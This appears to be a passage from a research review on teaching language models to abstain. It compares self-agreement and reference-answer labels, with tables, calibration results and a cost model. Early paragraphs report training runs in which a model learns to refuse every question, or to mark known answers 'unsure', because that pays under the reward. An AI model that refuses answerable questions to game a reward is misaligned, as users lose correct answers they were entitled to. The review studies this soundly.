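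The base models' accuracy can explain why only Granite collapsed. Without an option to refuse, Granite got 46.8% of the questions right, so answering everything would earn it an average of −0.06, which is better than a refusal reward of −0.25 but worse than one of 0. At that accuracy, a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones would earn the most by refusing everything once the refusal reward reaches 0. Qwen got 67.5% right and would earn 0.35 by answering everything, more than any refusal reward in the experiment. The percentages are rough because Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions.

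They also saw the opposite problem on mathematics questions with free-form answers. Granite almost never answered "I don't know" before training, so GRPO had hardly any refusals to reinforce, and the trained model refused none of the test questions. *KARL* (2026) describes how learning can also stall at the other extreme, when every response is a refusal. In groups that contain only wrong answers and refusals, a higher reward for refusing always favors refusal. Once all the responses in a group are refusals, the group no longer affects training.

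A gold-answer reward can therefore produce too many refusals, but a model that knows an answer still earns more by giving it, if the judge accepts it. With An and Xu's confidence reward alone, inconsistent answers marked "unsure" earn the maximum even if the model knows the answer. Neither Wei and colleagues nor Jha and colleagues trained a model on a reference-free reward, so their results don't compare the two sources on the same data.

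### Indirect evidence from reasoning problems

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared labels from self-agreement with labels from reference answers in mathematics, where the goal was more right answers rather than better refusals. Liu sampled solutions to 6,000 problems and fine-tuned models on those that matched the model's own majority answer, the majority answer of three other models, or the reference answer. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 1.5 points with its own majority answers, 4.5 with the other models' majority answers and 5.5 with the reference answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were 9.0, 8.5 and 10.5 points. Agreement across models seems to have helped the weaker model avoid reinforcing its own errors, but Liu trained each version only once. Liu also chose the training solutions before fine-tuning began, so the model could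 not manipulate its agreement as it learned.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) used GRPO to train on the same problems with either a majority-vote or a reference-answer reward. After 20 steps, accuracy on single MATH-500 answers had risen by 24 points with voting and 26 with reference answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with voting, compared with 84.5% with reference answers. The paper found that wrong majority labels pushed the model in unrelated directions and mostly canceled out across a batch of 256 problems, but errors that followed a shared rule did not. Flipping a fifth of the reference labels at random preserved the direction of the expected update, but choosing which labels to flip by response length removed most of its alignment with the reference update. This could be a problem for refusal tuning,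 because "unsure" is the same response to every question, so mistakes that reward it may add up instead of canceling.

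## When are reference answers worth their cost, and how few are enough?

A developer who labels every training question by self-agreement still needs some reference answers to decide how cautious the model should be and to measure how often it is wrong, so the choice is usually between a few reference answers and many. In the largest experiment on this choice, adding about 1,000 reference answers to self-agreement labels on more than half a million questions gave most of the benefit of having a reference answer for every question. Collecting more is worthwhile mainly when wrong answers have serious consequences or when the model is likely to repeat its errors.

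### Setting and checking a threshold

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues measured what the first few hundred reference answers add. They asked Qwen3-14B whether each of its own answers was true, which requires no reference answers, and withheld any answer whose estimated probability of being right was below a threshold $\tau$. A right answer scored $1-\tau$, a wrong one $-\tau$ and a refusal 0, so answering has a higher expected score than refusing only if the chance of being right is above $\tau$. The table averages the results at $\tau = 0.65$ and $\tau = 0.85$.

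| Method | Reference answers used for fitting | Score, TriviaQA | Coverage, TriviaQA | Hallucination rate, TriviaQA | Score, Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's own estimate | none | −0.075 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.229 |
| Same estimate, rescaled | 500 | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Separately trained selector, rescaled | 2,500 | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
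| Refusing everything | none | 0 | 0% | none | 0 |

The model was so overconfident that relying on its own confidence estimate did worse than refusing every question. Rescaling that estimate made the filter useful on TriviaQA, even though rescaling fits only two numbers and leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Refitting the same estimate with 2,000 more reference answers didn't improve it further. The extra answers helped only when Terven and colleagues used them to train a new selector, which could learn from the questions and answers themselves.

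All the reference answers came from TriviaQA, and on Natural Questions every method scored lower than refusing every question would have. Strict answer matching in the grading explains part of this shortfall. After a partial correction to the grading, the selector scored −0.004 on Natural Questions, which is indistinguishable from zero. Even so, a developer should take reference answers from the kind of questions that users will ask.

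To guarantee an error rate, *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) estimates the error rate at each threshold on a labeled set, computes an upper confidence bound, and picks the most permissive threshold whose bound meets the target. For a single threshold fixed in advance, 59 answers with no errors are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 answers with no errors. This check needs reference answers only for the questions the model answers.

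A developer can set a threshold that makes a model refuse a chosen share of questions without using reference answers. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), thresholds set on one half of a test set gave the intended abstention rate on the other half to within 1.2 percentage points on average. But a developer can't work out from a 40% refusal rate how many of the model's answers are wrong.

### A thousand reference answers and half a million questions

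*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, by Ni, Bi and colleagues, directly tests how few reference answers are enough. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to estimate, before answering a question, how likely they were to get it right. The roughly 560,000 training questions came from five datasets, including TriviaQA, Natural Questions and ParaRel.

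Each model gave one standard answer and 20 sampled answers to every question. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, judged how many samples meant the same as the standard answer and how many were right according to the reference. The model first learned to predict its self-agreement on all the questions. It then trained further on a small random set of labeled questions to predict the share of its samples that were right. Both stages minimized the squared difference between prediction and target. They changed only a small set of added parameters, so the answers stayed the same.

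The table gives the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. The first number in each cell is for the five training datasets, and the second is for five others, including SQuAD and PopQA.

| Source of the confidence score | Reference answers | Qwen, 7B | Qwen, 14B | Llama, 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 samples per test question, no training | none | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
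| Training on self-agreement | none | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.72 / 0.75 |
| Training on correctness | 1,000 | 0.73 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| Self-agreement, then correctness | 1,000 | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.80 |
| Training on correctness | about 560,000 | 0.86 / 0.86 | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.83 / 0.81 |

With 1,000 reference answers, the two-stage method reached 98% of the fully labeled in-domain score for the smaller Qwen model, 97% for the larger one and 96% for Llama. Counting only the improvement over the chance level of 0.5, it reached 95%, 93% and 89%, while 1,000 reference answers alone achieved only 65% to 75%.

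As the number of reference answers grew, training on correctness alone caught up with the two-stage method on questions that call for a written answer, but the two-stage method stayed ahead on MMLU's multiple-choice questions even when both used all 560,000 reference answers. Ni and colleagues take this as evidence that learning a signal internal to the model generalizes better than learning task-specific labels. On the other five unfamiliar datasets, both methods scored the same with full labeling, so those results don't support this conclusion, but most of the questions in those datasets come from Wikipedia, as the training questions do.

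Results differ widely between subjects, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, sampling alone gave the smaller Qwen model an AUROC of 0.90, slightly better than training on all the reference answers (0.89). On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, sampling gave 0.55, barely better than chance, and 1,000 reference answers raised the score to 0.82. Many of those questions ask which of two people or films fits a description, so wrong guesses may often agree. This dataset makes up a third of the in-domain test questions and accounts for much of the average gain. A developer can't assume that a new subject will behave like TriviaQA and needs a small labeled sample to check.

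For Llama, 1,000 reference answers gained only 2 or 3 points over sampling. However, the trained score needs no samples when a user asks a question. Training it took 21 answers per question, or about 12 million in total. Most of that sampling seems avoidable, because the smaller Qwen model did equally well with two samples per question instead of 20.

The experiment also used more than the headline 1,000 reference answers. Ni and colleagues used results on the in-domain test set, which has about 38,000 labeled questions, to choose which version of each trained model to keep. They did this for every trained method, so it may not have changed how the methods ranked, but a developer with only 1,000 reference answers couldn't choose versions this way.

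However, 1,000 reference answers may be more useful on their own if they all concern one subject. A random draw of 1,000 questions from the five training datasets contains only about 150 from TriviaQA. *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) trained a hallucination detector on a single benchmark and reached an AUROC of 0.84 with 100 labeled examples, compared with 0.86 using all of them.

### From a confidence score to a refusal

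Ni and colleagues' method produces a score, but the model still answers every question. One way to make it refuse is to set a cutoff on the score, as with a probe. Another is to use the score to mark training questions "answer" or "abstain", then do ordinary refusal tuning, as An and colleagues did with their correctness probe. Ni and colleagues tried neither. They did use 20% of each test set to choose cutoffs for measuring how often the score correctly predicted whether an answer would be right. For the in-domain tests alone, that took about 7,600 labeled questions.

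A cutoff based on how harmful errors are works only if a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. The usual measure of this is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among answers with similar confidence. For the smaller Qwen model, training on self-agreement alone gave a calibration error of 0.13 in-domain and 0.24 on unfamiliar datasets. The second stage, which used reference answers, reduced these to 0.05 and 0.06. The reference answers therefore improved the score's calibration as well as its ranking of answers.

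Without that correction, training can make calibration worse. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026), self-agreement had a calibration error of 0.093, but a model trained to state its self-agreement as its confidence had an error of 0.432. Training on the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true gave an error of 0.050, also without reference answers. So the choice of reference-free signal can matter a lot, but checking which one works requires labeled questions.

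A cutoff outside the model also lets the developer use reference answers that arrive later. Retraining gives less control over coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues retrained models with different rewards for refusing. Raising the reward from −1 (the same as for a wrong answer) to −0.9 abruptly reduced coverage, and further increases had little consistent effect.

### Using both signals on the same questions

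Ni and colleagues used self-agreement first and correctness second. Phillips and colleagues combined the two when the model answers, using a logistic regression to predict errors from semantic entropy and the output of a correctness probe. For each dataset, they used 700 labeled questions to train the probe and the regression, 150 to set thresholds and 150 for testing. They tested four models on TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical questions.

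Combining the probe with semantic entropy gave a higher AUROC than the probe alone in all twelve comparisons, but beat semantic entropy alone in only five. The average AUROC was 0.763 for semantic entropy, 0.758 for the combination and 0.727 for the probe. Adding correctness labels helped Qwen on all three datasets and Gemma on two, while Llama and Ministral did better with semantic entropy alone.

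A combination can do worse than one of its parts if it gives the other part too much weight. Phillips and colleagues trained the combination on the probe's predictions for the questions the probe was trained on, where it looks more reliable than it is. They acknowledge this bias and think it is mild. Using predictions on held-out questions would remove it. With 150 test questions per comparison, many of the differences could also be due to chance.

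Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, used both signals to choose examples for refusal tuning. They argue that labels based on correctness alone often give opposite targets to very similar questions, which teaches the model to refuse too much. Their remedy was to measure how similar the model's ten answers to each question were. Among the questions it usually got right, they kept those with the most similar answers. Among those it usually got wrong, they kept those with the least similar answers and marked them "I don't know". (For multiple-choice questions, they used the probabilities of the options instead.)

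They scored the tuned models with

$$THS = P_c - \frac{a}{w}\,P_w$$

where $P_c$ and $P_w$ are the percentages of questions answered rightly and wrongly after tuning, and $a$ and $w$ are the same percentages before it. The untuned model scores 0. The penalty for an error depends on how good the model was to begin with. For Llama 3, one wrong answer cancels two right ones on TriviaQA but only two thirds of one on Natural Questions.

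| Model | Selection of training questions | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | correctness | 11.3 | 11.1 | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| | correctness and certainty | 13.0 | 13.5 | 21.1 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | correctness | 20.4 | 12.2 | 18.8 | −0.1 |
| | correctness and certainty | 27.2 | 13.9 | 12.8 | −5.8 |

Adding certainty raised the score in six of eight comparisons but lowered it for Llama 3 on both sets of open questions. Training always used four refusals for every answer, so the share of refusals can't explain these differences. The full method also left out questions that the model began to get right after a short practice round of fine-tuning, and it beat selection by correctness in all eight comparisons.

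This selection mostly keeps questions on which the two kinds of label would agree. It tends to discard self-consistent errors, where a reference answer adds the most information. That might explain why Llama 3's wrong answers on TriviaQA rose from 13.2% to 18.0% of all questions. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of adding certainty to correctness, but they did not train a version on certainty alone, so they could not measure how much correctness adds.

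A small experiment suggests that self-agreement is most useful as a supplement when reference answers are few. *Semantic Entropy as a Regularizer for LLM Calibration* (2026), a blog post, describes training a model with reinforcement learning to state its confidence. With 5,000 TriviaQA questions, stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 5 points after training on correctness, 22 after training on self-agreement and 13 after training on an equal mixture of the two. With 1,600 questions, a second pass of training on correctness cut accuracy from 50% to 32%, while accuracy after two passes with the mixture was 44%. Each result comes from a single run, so the differences might not recur.

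### How much a wrong answer has to cost

Suppose a developer already has a small labeled set and is considering buying $n$ more reference answers. Each costs $c$, including the work of matching the model's answers to it, and having them saves $S$ in sampling costs. The developer expects $Q$ questions from users, and each wrong answer does harm worth $H$. If $g_{few}$ and $g_{many}$ are the shares of all questions that the model would answer wrongly with the small and the large set, then the purchase pays off when

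$$nc - S < Q\,(g_{few} - g_{many})\,H$$

This assumes matched coverage. If the larger set lets the model answer more questions correctly, the right-hand side should also include the value of those answers.

In this invented example, a model receives 100,000 questions and answers 40,000 of them. Each reference answer costs \$5, and sampling for self-agreement costs \$500 in total.

| | Self-agreement only | Self-agreement plus 1,000 reference answers | 10,000 reference answers |
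| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination rate | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Wrong answers | 8,000 | 6,400 | 6,000 |
| Cost of labels and sampling | \$500 | \$5,500 | \$50,000 |
| Total cost if an error costs \$1 | \$8,500 | \$11,900 | \$56,000 |
| Total cost if an error costs \$20 | \$160,500 | \$133,500 | \$170,000 |
| Total cost if an error costs \$500 | \$4,000,500 | \$3,205,500 | \$3,050,000 |

The first 1,000 reference answers prevent 1,600 errors, at about \$3 per error. The other 9,000 prevent 400 more, at about \$111 per error. Of these options, the cheapest is therefore to buy no reference answers if an error costs less than about \$3, the first 1,000 if it costs between \$3 and \$111, and all 10,000 if it costs more. These thresholds fall as the model is used more. Because the cost of labels is fixed, ten times as many questions would cut the cost per prevented error to a tenth.

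The difference in hallucination rate is the hardest number to estimate. The matched-coverage experiments detected no difference between the two kinds of label, but they could have missed one of several percentage points. In this example, if 10,000 reference answers lower the rate by 5 points compared with self-agreement alone, they prevent 2,000 errors and pay for themselves when an error costs more than about \$25, but if they don't lower the rate, they never pay for themselves. A developer who knows only the published results could therefore justify either buying the full set or using self-agreement alone. A few hundred reference answers from the actual subject would narrow the range of plausible differences.

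### Four cases

Public question sets such as TriviaQA come with reference answers, so the developer only has to match the model's answers to them. The developer can also use the reference answers to improve the model's accuracy. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning and then withheld the least confident answers. Before this training, semantic entropy did slightly better than a correctness probe. Afterwards, a probe refitted to the improved model left an average hallucination rate 1.1 to 3.0 points lower than semantic entropy did when both methods answered the same share of questions. Training for accuracy had weakened some models' own confidence signals, especially Llama's.

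Money saved on reference answers is better spent on checking whether responses match them. When Terven and colleagues had a person review 62 responses that exact matching had marked wrong, 40 turned out to be right. They did not choose the responses at random, so the overall error rate is probably different. Language models judge matches more consistently. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), two models from different companies gave the same verdict on 94% of 3,600 responses.

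A small labeled set is best suited to subjects that usually lack reference answers, such as a company's internal matters or a new field. Labeling is most informative for questions on which the model's samples agree, because the model will answer these and self-agreement can't be used to identify which answers are wrong. If an expert checks 200 such answers and finds ten errors, the error rate is about 5%, give or take 3 points. The expert only has to judge an existing answer, which is often quicker than writing one. A smaller sample of the questions the model declined would show how many it could have answered.

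Ni and colleagues' result may not fully apply here, because they had more than half a million unlabeled questions for the first stage. They found that this stage worked less well with fewer questions, and a company may have only a few thousand.

Reference answers have a recurring cost when facts change, because they have to be updated. If half the answers change each year and each update costs \$5, keeping 10,000 answers current costs \$25,000 a year, while keeping 1,000 current costs \$2,500. Self-agreement avoids this cost, but it misses outdated answers that the model repeats. For questions about current officeholders or prices, it probably makes more sense for the model to refuse or look up the answer, regardless of the label. A small, regularly updated set of reference answers can then be used to check the remaining questions.

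More reference answers are worth collecting when misconceptions are widespread or the stakes are high. By a rough estimate, self-agreement already misses errors on about 2% to 6% of all questions in ordinary trivia, and misconceptions increase that number. It isn't clear that 1,000 reference answers would be enough to correct this, because Ni and colleagues did not test on misconceptions, and learning that one popular belief is false may not help a model recognize another.

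High stakes make each error more harmful and call for a stricter threshold. In Terven and colleagues' experiment on TriviaQA, the extra 2,000 reference answers changed coverage most at the stricter setting. With $\tau$ at 0.65, the rescaled estimate and the trained selector both answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's hallucination rate was 16%, compared with 23% for the rescaled estimate. With $\tau$ at 0.85, where the penalty for an error is almost six times the reward for a right answer, the rescaled estimate let through only two of 2,000 answers. The selector answered 21% of the questions and got 11% of those wrong.

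Reference answers can't make up for a model that can answer too few questions correctly. On MedicalQA, the four models that Phillips and colleagues tested got only 17% to 23% of questions right. Even with 700 labeled questions for training, the combined score missed its target error rates by an average of 37 to 66 points, depending on the model. Some of these figures are inflated because a system that answered nothing was counted as having the untuned model's error rate. A hundred or so reference answers would have been enough to show that these models were wrong about most of the questions.
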